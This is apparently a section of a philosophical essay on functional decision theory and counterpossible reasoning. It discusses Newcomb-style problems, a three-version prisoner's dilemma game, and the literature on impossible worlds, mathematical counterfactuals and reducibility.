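In the twin dilemma, setting one player's act does not change the other's. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so she defects. Likewise, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

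*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose instead, sets the output of the function that the agent computes:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever her decision procedure returns on these inputs. She can use the name without knowing the value, so the formula isn't circular. The graph G now has to show logical as well as causal dependence. In the twin dilemma, both players' acts depend on the variable, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

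When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, Yudkowsky and Soares require her to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her decision procedure's output. The predictor's prediction is one of these, but not everything that correlates with her choice is. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion that some people have causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking keeps her probability of cancer the same when she imagines giving up, and she smokes.

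### The complaint about impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT is the theory with the defective suppositions. Suppose a CDT agent meets a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If we ask what would have happened if she had taken one box, she says she would have left with nothing. She is supposing that the perfect predictor made a mistake. They compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

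The comparison depends on the term "well-functioning". As with the faulty calculator in Paris, a causal decision theorist can say that her supposition describes a predictor who was wrong this once. That is unlikely if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and if the predictor is perfect, she has to suppose otherwise. So the supposition is coherent, but that doesn't show that it is a good guide to action.

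A case based on an old story, *Death in Damascus*, suggests that causal decision theory (CDT) can lead to a terrible choice. An agent in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in the city listed in his appointment book. The listing is based on a perfect prediction of whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. She values survival at $1,000,000, and letting the coin decide would give her an even chance of it. A CDT agent turns the coin down, even though she believes she will certainly die without it. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one of the cities seems to offer an even chance or better without paying for the coin.

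This is a strong point against relying on suppositions that change only the act, but it doesn't show that changing a function's output makes sense.

### What the formula takes for granted

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of the counterpossibles their theory needs, and they call this its "main drawback" relative to CDT. They wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to the scenario where that sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one. The formula above doesn't need this operator because someone supplies the graph G, whose arrows already contain the answers to the hard questions.

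They regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would differ.

The mathematicians, however, don't know which of the two claims is the contradiction. An agent who hasn't finished deliberating is in the same position, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) relies on this. If f is the agent's decision function and f(x) = b, then f(x) = c is impossible, but it may still seem conceptually possible to her before she chooses. Topper treats counterfactual reasoning as a conceptual tool, and would judge decision theories by how well the agents who follow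 them do. This is reasonable, but we can't judge a tool until it gives an answer, and different ways of drawing the arrows give different answers.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a graph-based proposal for *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of FDT. Each algorithm gets a node in the graph. The agent sets the node for her own algorithm to one action, works out the effects on the rest of the graph, and records the expected payoff. She repeats this for every other action and takes the one with the highest expected payoff.

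Whoever builds the graph has to find the algorithms in a world made of transistors and molecules. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent is to recognise her own algorithm if her opponent's copy is in a foreign programming language or otherwise obfuscated. The graph also has to represent inexact copies, such as an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If arrows run to the opponent's act from both her node and a random variable, she can calculate that cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Without the arrow from her node, she would defect.

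We know where to draw the arrow when the opponent refers to the agent. But Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for algorithms that only correlate with the agent's, or for opponents who rely on an imperfect model of her. They say they would need a better notion of how changing one logical fact can affect another.

### A game with three versions

In one example, two players each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma above. A referee runs a third program and pays the players only if all three outputs match. Separate teams wrote the three programs to the same specification, as in N-version programming. Each program should return "defect" if the payoffs for defecting (3 and 1) add up to more than the payoffs for cooperating (2 and 0), and "cooperate" otherwise.

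| Version | Calculation | Comparison | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's | 3 + 1 and 2 + 0 | 4 > 2 | defect |
| Second player's | (3 − 2) + (1 − 0) | 2 > 0 | defect |
| Referee's | 3 − 2 and 0 − 1 | 1 > −1 | defect |

The versions use different algorithms but return the same output for any four whole numbers, so they compute the same function. All three defect, and each player gets 1.

If the first player's program had cooperated, her payoff would have depended on what made it cooperate. If a cosmic ray had changed the output of that one run, the outputs would have been cooperate, defect and defect, and she would have got 0. She would also have got 0 if her team had written different code and the other teams had kept theirs. If every version had returned "cooperate", she would have got 2.

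In these cases the referee makes no difference to her, since a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 anyway. The referee does matter if the programs in fact cooperate. Suppose the specification is to cooperate if mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection. All three versions then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If only the first version had defected, she would have got 3 without the referee but 0 with the referee, because the third version exposes the difference. If all three had defected, she would have got 1.

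The table adds a case in which both players' versions change but the referee's does not. It gives the first player's payoff without the referee, then with her.

| What changes | All defect; suppose the first cooperates | All cooperate; suppose the first defects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first version | 0, then 0 | 3, then 0 |
| Both players' versions | 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| All three versions | 2, then 2 | 1, then 1 |

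The referee gives even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose the first player can choose her program's output, and believes that the other two versions both cooperate with probability q and both defect otherwise. She expects 2q from cooperating and 1 − q from defecting, so she should cooperate if q is above 1/3. The check causes a mismatch to lower her payoff, so she doesn't have to suppose anything about functions.

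An FDT agent who compares the outputs uses the bottom row and prefers getting 2 to getting 1. If she is wrong about the referee's version and the middle row is correct, she would get 0 by cooperating when all three versions in fact defect.

### An argument from recomputation

Several authors' points combine into an argument that no such supposition can be consistent:

1. Something other than the agent computes or checks the output of her decision procedure.
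2. When we suppose that the procedure returned something else, we leave that other thing working correctly.
3. It therefore yields the true output.
4. So the supposed situation contradicts itself.

The twins and predictors in (1) come from Yudkowsky and Soares, and (2) is how people usually understand an intervention. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on objections he first wrote as a referee for a philosophy journal, and MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) come close to (3) and (4). Both critics hold that one false mathematical claim conflicts with the rest of mathematics, though neither puts the argument in these four steps.

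#### Whether anything else computes the output

Premise (1) is true of the three-version game by design, but it is less often true of predictors. As MacAskill points out, a predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she may have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, and expect the agent to find it hard to leave behind. She can make either prediction without running the agent's procedure or anything like it. On the most natural reading of FDT, such a prediction is merely correlated with the agent's choice, as the lesion is, so an FDT agent would take both boxes.

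MacAskill thinks this covers most ways of predicting people and removes much of the motivation for the theory. Abram Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. Whoever is right, the argument from recomputation doesn't apply here, because nothing in the situation recomputes the decision.

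MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may compute the negative of each sum, or it may compute what ours does and use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the machine determines which. If loose enough interpretations count, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure step for step, and would then have to change along with her decision.

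In our game the referee settles the matter by comparing the printed words, but few predictors come with such a rule. Still, this objection is a bigger problem for FDT than for premise (1), because the argument needs only one clear case of recomputation, whereas an FDT agent needs to know every case.

If we suppose that the *function* returned something else, the contradiction doesn't need premise (1). Robinson arithmetic refutes the supposition even if nobody runs a second version. If someone does run one, the conflict also has consequences in the world, such as the referee withholding a payment.

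#### Whether it would go on working correctly

FDT rejects premise (2), at least on one reading. "Working correctly" could mean that a program returns whatever the function returns, or that it carries out each of its instructions. Under FDT, the second player's version still works correctly in the first sense, because we suppose a new output for the function and the program returns it. But it can't also work correctly in the second sense while arithmetic stays the same. It has calculated that (3 − 2) + (1 − 0) is 2 and that 2 is greater than 0, so its instructions call for "defect".

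Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail and how the failure would affect other algorithms and logical statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

Suppose that 3 + 1 is 2 instead of 4. The first of the three versions then has equal totals, so it returns "cooperate". The other two never add 3 and 1, so they still defect, and the referee pays nothing. But if we follow the consequences further, 4 = 2, and removing two successors from each side gives 2 = 0. The second version's total is then no greater than 0, so it cooperates too. The referee's version compares 1 with −1, which differ by 2 and are therefore equal, so it also cooperates. If we keep the rest of arithmetic, though, we can still derive that 2 is greater than 0, so we get both answers. The first player's payoff is 0 or 2 depending on how far we follow the contradiction.

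The graph in the FDT formula does not show this choice. It has one node for the function and an arrow to each version, but no nodes for 3 + 1 or for "2 is greater than 0". Setting the function's node produces no contradiction, just as setting a sum to 7 produced none in Makhija's three-variable model, because in both cases the model leaves out the arithmetic that the new value would contradict.

Differently written programs that compute the same function change along with it, because Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence by the function. Soares and Fallenstein usually speak of the same *algorithm*, which on a strict reading would exclude the other two versions.

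Checkers are a harder case. Suppose the referee has no version of the procedure herself, but goes through the record of each player's run and pays nothing if any step breaks the instructions. Her function differs from the players' because it takes a record and returns "valid" or "invalid". If we leave it unchanged, it rejects a record that ends with "4 > 2, so cooperate", and cooperating earns 0. If we change it too, we have to decide what it would return for other records that contain the same step.

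Or suppose the referee has a written proof, from the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, that the first version returns "defect". Supposing that it had returned something else might alter a line of the proof, make one of the steps invalid, or leave the proof intact with a false conclusion. The rule that "all and only" the dependent things change doesn't help, because the question is which things are dependent. This seems a more serious gap than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, since the payoff depends on it even in a game this small.

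#### From the true output to a contradiction

Step (3) holds only if the other thing has the right input and never fails. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, we can suppose that the agent acted differently and leave the predictor unchanged, and the result is improbable but possible.

Step (4) depends on what we supposed. If we supposed only that the first run returned "cooperate", the referee finds a mismatch and pays nobody. This is no more contradictory than the alarm in the adding program. A contradiction follows if we also suppose that the first run was sound, or if we supposed that the function itself had a different output.

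A CDT agent can therefore accept the first three steps and deny the fourth, since she supposes a different act, not a different function. An FDT agent has to stop at (2). The argument works only against someone who changes a function's output while keeping the rest of mathematics fixed, which Schwarz suspects FDT agents do.

### What else the supposition would change

Schwarz starts from how mathematicians suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including an explicit contradiction. If an agent reasoned this way about her own output, everything would follow from it. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

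Soares and Fallenstein agree that formal logic gives no grounds for preferring one of these consequences, but their example suggests that some counterpossibles are better than others. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That statement seems sound now, and it would still seem sound after someone proved that P and NP are different. The example is intuitively convincing, but it doesn't supply a method for deciding which counterpossibles are better.

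Schwarz also worries that supposing a different output makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. Presumably an agent who supposes that her procedure returns "cooperate" is still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate her payoffs if she weren't sure whether 0 = 1. But those axioms imply that the procedure returns "defect", and the rules of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. So "cooperate" and "defect" both get probability 1, and because they exclude each other, the probability of one or the other is 2. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

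He also asks whether a function that we suppose returns "cooperate" for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 would still return "cooperate" if all four payoffs were doubled. If not, we have supposed a function with an odd exception. If so, an agent might choose an option in this game because of the payoff she would get in another game under the same supposition. The formula doesn't determine which is the case unless someone has drawn the arrows between the inputs.

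Even with the right arrows, Schwarz thinks that changing every run of a procedure leads to bad advice. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the procedure returned "don't", the man might never have existed. He would rather exist, even miserably, so he has children. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* defends FDT against Schwarz. In the discussion of it, one participant accepts that FDT recommends having children, because agents who do better on average have children in this case, just as they stay silent with a twin.

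MacAskill worries that the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws of nature, because physics depends on mathematics. It might contain no atoms, let alone boxes of money. The same would be true of a world where a decision function had a different output. An FDT agent who compared such worlds would find nothing of value in any of them except the actual one. MacAskill says that without an account that rules this out, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory.

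In his best-known case, *Bomb*, an agent sees two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box because the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor left a note saying so. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times.

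Under FDT, the agent should take the left box. If her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. The simulation has already finished and she has read its result, yet that result is different in the case she supposes. The formula allows this because an FDT agent does not condition on what she has observed, and uses it only to select which variable to set.

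Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same reasoning in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an FDT agent who sees the million still leaves the $1,000. They argue that agents with that policy are the ones who nearly always find a million there. MacAskill replies, in effect, that someone looking at a bomb should not care how agents with her policy usually fare. His objection is about which observations to keep fixed, and solving the problem of counterpossibles would not remove it.

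### Supposing a different procedure instead

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant like this, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor predicts her actual function, d. To keep the prediction consistent with her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the other function, which again requires the impossible supposition.

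That reply works if the predictor studied d in the abstract. But suppose the predictor examined the agent herself, and would have examined whatever procedure she used. If she had used a different one, the prediction would have been different for ordinary causal reasons.

Kocurek develops this into the first of two claims in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "If the number on the Paris display were odd" can mean that the display shows a different number, which is possible, or that 7336, the number it actually shows, is odd, which is impossible. Similarly, "If the agent's decision algorithm returned 'one box'" can mean that she uses a different algorithm, or that the particular function she actually uses returns "one box". Only the second reading is a counterpossible.

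Kocurek argues that the first reading is usually the right one and gives the verdicts that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and Death in Damascus. (He grants those verdicts for the sake of argument, and favours CDT himself.) The two readings come together only under a condition he calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. Write δ for the function that the agent actually uses, δ̂ for whichever function she uses, and ‖ for "on the supposition that":

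$$P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \hat\delta \text{ recommends } a)=P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \delta \text{ recommends } a)=1$$

In words, the condition is that the agent is certain she would still be using the same function even if it had recommended something else. Most people lack this certainty because they don't know which function they use. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has been through years of therapy or a series of brain scans. He thinks the condition may suit artificial agents better, because they may have access to their own source code.

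Even an agent who reads her own source code learns only which function she uses. That doesn't quite establish that she would have used it whatever it returned. If the first player's program had cooperated, the most likely explanation would be that her team had written different code.

In the three-version game, the payoff under the possible reading depends on why the program would have been different. If only the first team had departed from the specification, she would get 0. If the specification had been "cooperate", all three teams would have written programs that cooperate, and she would get 2. Every program would then carry out its instructions correctly, and no mathematics would have to change.

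This looks like the simplest solution wherever the versions have a common source. It doesn't help with the calculators that humans and aliens built independently. If the two civilisations had each built a player for the twin dilemma, changing the human program would not change the alien one. An FDT agent can change both only by changing the function they both compute. Kocurek's three verdicts don't cover a game between independent twins.

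### Keeping the probabilities in order

Kocurek also claims that the problem is solvable even when the agent does need a counterpossible. He answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities by separating the language the agent reasons in from the language a theorist uses to describe her. If she supposes that some sentence A is both true and not true, then "A and not A" has probability 1 in her language under that supposition. If the theorist uses separate symbols for the ordinary "and" and "not", the ordinary contradiction can still have probability 0, so the theorist's probabilities obey the usual rules throughout.

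On this approach, the agent supposes something impossible by temporarily reading her words differently, so we don't have to posit a world in which mathematical truths fail. To find out what follows, she looks for readings that make the supposition true and checks what else they make true. Kocurek concedes that this isn't a complete theory, because people consider only a few reasonable readings, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context.

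The three versions show that this leaves the payoff open. If the agent reads "greater than" as false of 4 and 2 but otherwise normal, the first version's instructions lead to "cooperate" and the others' still lead to "defect", so she gets 0. If she reads it as also false of 2 and 0, and of 1 and −1, all three versions cooperate and she gets 2. Both readings come with coherent probabilities. Kocurek has a good answer to the charge that the supposition must be incoherent, but its coherence doesn't determine whether the payoff is 0 or 2.

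He suggests that artificial agents might learn which dependences to use by finding out which graphs lead to the highest payoffs across a range of typical situations. An agent in the three-version game could notice that the versions agreed on every set of payoffs she had tried, whether they cooperated or defected, and infer that they would have agreed here. This is evidence about what the versions do when the function really returns "cooperate" for other payoffs, but no amount of play could show her what they would do if it returned "cooperate" for these.

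## Changing more of mathematics to keep the supposition consistent

In the three-version game, the supposition that every program had returned "cooperate" contradicted arithmetic, and the first player's payoff depended on how much arithmetic we changed to keep the supposition consistent. Philosophers have tried to work out how to make such changes, mostly because they think some counterpossibles are false, whereas the standard theories make all of them vacuously true.

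### Whether every counterpossible is true

In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) call people who accept this result *vacuists*. Their main example against the result comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle is impossible, but if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America presumably wouldn't have cared, since they would never have heard about it. A vacuist has to accept both that they would have cared and that they wouldn't have.

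Timothy Williamson, who defends vacuism, agrees that this sounds wrong but thinks we should distrust the impression. One of his reasons is that his opponents need a weaker logic. Normally, if B would be true in some supposed case and C follows logically from B, then C would be true in that case too. Anyone who holds that some counterpossibles are false has to restrict this rule, because everything follows from a contradiction. Berto and colleagues accept the restriction but point out that the rule still works whenever the supposition is possible, so restricting it doesn't affect ordinary reasoning.

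They treat swapping names the same way. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, then it would have hit Phosphorus. The swap works here because the rocket could have stayed on course. It doesn't work under the impossible supposition that Hesperus was not Phosphorus, so it doesn't follow that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

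Williamson also thinks the examples lead to contradictions when we reason them through. Suppose someone who was asked for 5 + 7 answered 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, it seems that the answer would still be wrong. But Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Someone who gave 0 right answers would therefore have given 1, so the answer would also have been right.

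This is much like our derivation of 0 = 9 from 7345. Berto and colleagues don't dispute the steps, only whether we should keep all the facts they rely on. To conclude that the answer would be wrong, we need only that it was 11 and that 11 isn't 13. To conclude that it would be right, we also need the rule that lowering one term by 1 lowers the sum by 1. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has already changed how addition works, so it is odd to insist on keeping this rule. In a proof by contradiction, however, we do keep all such rules, because we want to show that the supposition conflicts with them.

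Williamson separately explains why some counterpossibles seem false. He thinks that once people accept "if A were true, B would be", they reject "if A were true, B would not be" as a rule of thumb. The rule is reliable only when A is possible. We correctly judge that the children wouldn't have cared, then wrongly reject the claim that they would have.

Berto and colleagues look for cases where the rule of thumb makes the wrong prediction. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining", though the rule should make us reject one of them. If we end the sentence with "it would be Tuesday" or "it would not be Tuesday", both versions seem false, though under the rule we reject a claim only after accepting its opposite. These cases count against Williamson's explanation, but perhaps not heavily, since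 few people have firm opinions about what day it would be if it were raining and not raining.

### Impossible worlds

Berto and colleagues add *impossible worlds* to the standard theory so that counterpossibles can be false. At a possible world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. At an impossible world, the model assigns each sentence a truth value independently of the others. The sum can be 7345 at such a world without 0 being 9, even though we can derive one from the other. For any collection of sentences and any sentence outside it, there may be a world where everything in the collection is true and the other sentence isn't.

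"If A were true, B would be true" is then true if B holds at every world that is just like ours except that A is true there. Berto and colleagues suggest some conditions these worlds must meet. A must be true at all of them, and if A is actually true, our world must be one of them. If A is possible, they must all be possible worlds.

None of these conditions ranks one impossible world above another. In one world, 6288 + 1048 is 7345 and both calculators show 7345. In another, only the Paris calculator does, and in a third, the Tokyo calculator shows 12. Most people would discard the third, but the semantics allows a model that selects it.

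Berto and colleagues leave the selection to context, as the standard theory does for ordinary counterfactuals. In a discussion of finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers, it can be right to say that if there were a largest number, there would be a largest prime. In a proof that there is no largest prime, we would keep the fact that every number has a successor. This is plausible, but context has to rule out more candidates here than for an ordinary counterfactual, where the laws of logic and arithmetic already exclude most of them.

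### Cicadas and the number 13

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) offer a procedure for narrowing the choice. They study mathematical explanations of physical facts, and their main example is North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years. Suppose the cicadas' predators also appear at regular intervals, and ecological conditions limit the cicadas to cycles of 12 to 18 years. A 14-year cicada would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. A 13-year cicada would coincide only with those that have cycles of 1 or 13 years, because 13 is prime. If this explains the 13-year cycle, it should be true that the cicadas would not have had that cycle if 13 had not been prime.

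As with any counterfactual, we hold some facts fixed, change one and follow the effects. Baron and colleagues warn against holding too much fixed. If John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, it would follow that blue was green only if we kept the fact that the jacket he wore was green. They think people who derive 0 = 1 from the supposition that 5 + 7 is 13 make the same mistake.

For the mathematical part, we start by holding some portion of number theory fixed and making the change. If this leads to a contradiction, we hold less fixed and try again, until we reach the largest portion that produces no contradiction. There may be several such portions, none of them contained in another, in which case Baron and colleagues tell us to choose the one "that interests you", depending on the context.

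They apply this to the supposition that 13 has 2 and 6 as factors. To make it true, they replace multiplication with an operation they call multiplication\*, which returns 13 for 2 and 6 but otherwise matches ordinary multiplication. They also keep the correspondence between numbers and years fixed. A 13-year period then divides into six two-year periods or two six-year ones, so 13-year cicadas would encounter predators with those cycles and would not have evolved.

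The procedure should not make every such statement true. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, the cicadas would be unaffected, because ecological conditions rule out predators with cycles that long. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be worse than it is now, and 13 years would still be a good choice.

Numbers describe much besides cicadas. If a change in arithmetic turned gravity's inverse-square law into an inverse-cube law, there would be no galaxies and no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore keep only the link between numbers and cicada life cycles, and allow the others to fail. This could answer MacAskill's worry that a world with different arithmetic might contain no boxes of money. But they don't defend keeping this link in particular. They assume the statements about cicadas have the truth values they expect, and work out what we must hold fixed to get them.

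They then put the example into a structural-equation model. Each variable stands for a statement and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A statement that depends on others takes the lowest of their values, so it is true only if they all are. One variable stands for the statement that 13 and 17 have no factor in common with 2 or 3, which depends on 13 and 17 being prime. Setting this variable to 0 replaces its equation, as in Pearl's interventions, and makes the statement that the cicadas evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years false too. Removing the predator with a two-year cycle has the same effect, and the method handles mathematical and non-mathematical changes in the same way.

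However, the model is coarser than the procedure. Its variable for "13 is prime" is 0 whether we give 13 the factors 2 and 6 or the factors 19 and 23. The 0 passes down the graph in both cases and the cicadas lose their cycles, but Baron and colleagues want this result only in the first case. They distinguish the two by working out how the new factors would affect the predators, and the graph doesn't include that reasoning.

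### How far the change spreads

Baron and colleagues claim that multiplication\* preserves the theorems of ordinary multiplication, apart from whatever we have to disturb to change the factors of 13. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, finds trouble within a few steps. Multiply 2, 2 and 3:

$$2\times^*(2\times^*3)=2\times^*6=13,\qquad (2\times^*2)\times^*3=4\times^*3=12$$

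She concludes that 12 would equal 13, but this follows only if we also insist that brackets make no difference to a product. A multiplication table with one altered entry is consistent. She is right, though, that the change affects more than 13. The theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique set of prime factors fails, because 2, 2 and 3 now produce both 12 and 13. The rule for multiplying out brackets also fails, because 2 ×\* (5 + 1) is 13, but 2 ×\* 5 and 2 ×\* 1 add up to 12. And 6 is now a factor of 13, which is a factor of 26, but 6 is still not a factor of 26.

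Baron and colleagues expect loose ends like these and think we can ignore most of them. When we suppose that Suzy didn't throw a rock, we don't ask what stopped her arm. Similarly, they say we need to remove only the contradictions that matter to the question, and can "push the lump in the carpet away from the area we care about".

Changing more of mathematics doesn't always move the contradiction far enough away. The paper's own model includes a predator with a three-year cycle, and whether it would coincide with a 13-year cicada depends on whether a part of a part is still a part. If 13 years divide into two six-year periods, and each of those into two three-year periods, then it would. But 4 ×\* 3 is still 12, and multiplication\* never returns 13 for 3 and another number, which implies that it wouldn't.

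In a follow-up paper from 2020, which Kasirzadeh summarises, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley add two guidelines. The first is to hold fixed the general principles that the changed fact depends on, which they call *upstream*, and let the *downstream* facts, which depend on the changed fact, vary. The second is to preserve as many as possible of a number's *intrinsic* properties, meaning those that any exact duplicate of it would share. Kasirzadeh replies that 2, 3 and 4 come before 12 and 13 in the construction of the numbers, so they are upstream on any natural reading, and the conflict over 2 × 2 × 3 remains. She also doubts that anyone knows what a duplicate of a number would be.

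### Whether the effects depend on the mathematics

Kasirzadeh's second objection is that, even if we avoid contradiction, there may be no independent effects to follow. The statement about 19 and 23 is false only because Baron and colleagues keep the ecological limit of 18 years. If the correspondence between numbers and years is supposed to change the physical world to fit the new arithmetic, she asks why it shouldn't change that limit too.

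In purely mathematical examples, the effect follows too easily from the supposition. The product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6, partly because at least one of them is even. Suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 were even. Their product would then be odd and so not divisible by 6. Kasirzadeh objects that this hardly counts as following a change through to its effects, because the conclusion adds little to the supposition.

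She also describes another way for 13 not to be prime, in which its only factor is 1 and it does not divide itself. The cicadas would then coincide with fewer predators than they do now, so a 13-year cycle would be even better. This removes one factor, whereas Baron and colleagues add two, so it is the smaller change by a simple count. But it makes "if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" false, and the procedure was meant to support that statement.

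Her third problem is that such suppositions have no explanatory benefit. We can learn by throwing rocks at windows, or not throwing them, but we can't try out a different 13. She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication\* because it delivers the answer they wanted, and that someone who wanted the opposite answer could design another operation. Baron and colleagues describe their method in a similar way. Choosing an operation to fit the answer isn't a serious fault if we already know that primeness explains the life cycles and want to see what that commits us to, but it matters much more to an agent who is trying to find out what would happen. How pure mathematics could explain anything physical is also disputed. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* (Fraser 2026) argues that prominent accounts fail and proposes a new one.

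### Whether the supposition is still about the same thing

In *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, Tump (2021) objects that the procedure changes the structure of the numbers, so the supposition is no longer about the natural numbers. It is then hard to connect the supposition to the cicadas, whose years we count with the ordinary numbers.

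Baron and colleagues discuss a related worry, that when we suppose 17 had other factors, we only imagine using the word "17" for some other number. They reply that we can ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, yet neither seems to be about words. They also compare numbers with people. We can suppose that Malcolm Turnbull had never become prime minister of Australia and still be talking about Turnbull, either because the person we imagine resembles him enough or because we stipulate that it is him. Similarly, if 17 had other factors, it would still come between 16 and 18 and be the number of the Star in a tarot deck.

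This defence is reasonable for numbers but works less well for functions. A function is nothing more than its pairing of inputs with outputs, whereas Turnbull is more than a list of the offices he has held. Multiplication\* already exists alongside multiplication, and it has always paired 2 and 6 with 13. It is only impossible for *multiplication* to do so. When we follow the procedure, we actually work out what would happen if years divided according to multiplication\* instead.

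We can coherently ask what would happen if every calculator that now adds followed some other function instead. In one respect, this suits FDT better than supposing that one team had written different code, because calculators built independently by humans and aliens would change together. We would still have to say which function they follow and what following it would involve inside each machine.

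### Algorithms that cannot exist

Impossible suppositions seem more informative in the theory of computation. As we saw earlier, no algorithm decides for every program whether it halts. No algorithm solves the *validity problem* either, which is to decide whether a sentence of standard logic is true however we interpret its non-logical words, and none decides which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, compares two claims about what would follow if some algorithm solved the validity problem. The first is that some algorithm would solve the halting problem, and the second is that some algorithm would decide all truths of arithmetic. Specialists accept the first and reject the second. Yet on the usual view algorithms are abstract objects that exist necessarily or not at all, so the supposition is impossible and a vacuist must count both claims as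 true.

To distinguish the halting problem from arithmetical truth, specialists imagine a Turing machine with an *oracle*, a device that correctly answers any question about validity. They can prove that some program for this machine solves the halting problem and that no program for it decides all the truths of arithmetic. In their terms, the halting problem is *reducible* to the validity problem, and arithmetical truth isn't.

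Jenny argues that textbooks explain reducibility with these counterfactuals. If they were all true, every unsolvable problem would be reducible to every other, and there would be nothing left to study in the theory. He thinks philosophers should revise their account of counterfactuals before they conclude that an established branch of mathematics has no subject.

Jenny also has a precise way to choose the nearest impossible world. Mathematicians group problems that are reducible to each other, and order the groups by difficulty. Each of his worlds is a collection of these groups, and the problems in them count as solvable in that world. If a world contains a problem, it must also contain everything reducible to that problem. The nearest world where the validity problem is solvable therefore adds the halting problem, but not arithmetical truth, which is much harder.

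Vacuists can use Williamson's rule of thumb to explain the specialists' judgments, by saying that the specialists accept that arithmetical truth would still be undecidable if validity were decidable, and then reject the opposite statement out of habit. This explains the rejection, but not why they accept that statement about arithmetic and don't accept the corresponding one about the halting problem. They do so because of the theorems about oracles.

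Those theorems suggest a better reply for the vacuist. Perhaps the textbook sentences are shorthand for something possible, namely that an algorithm could solve the halting problem if it were given complete information about validity. Jenny admits that this reading gives the right verdict in every case, but he objects that readers of a standard textbook by Hartley Rogers have to understand reducibility through counterfactuals before they reach oracle machines. That may be how people learn the idea, but it doesn't show that the mathematics needs impossible suppositions.

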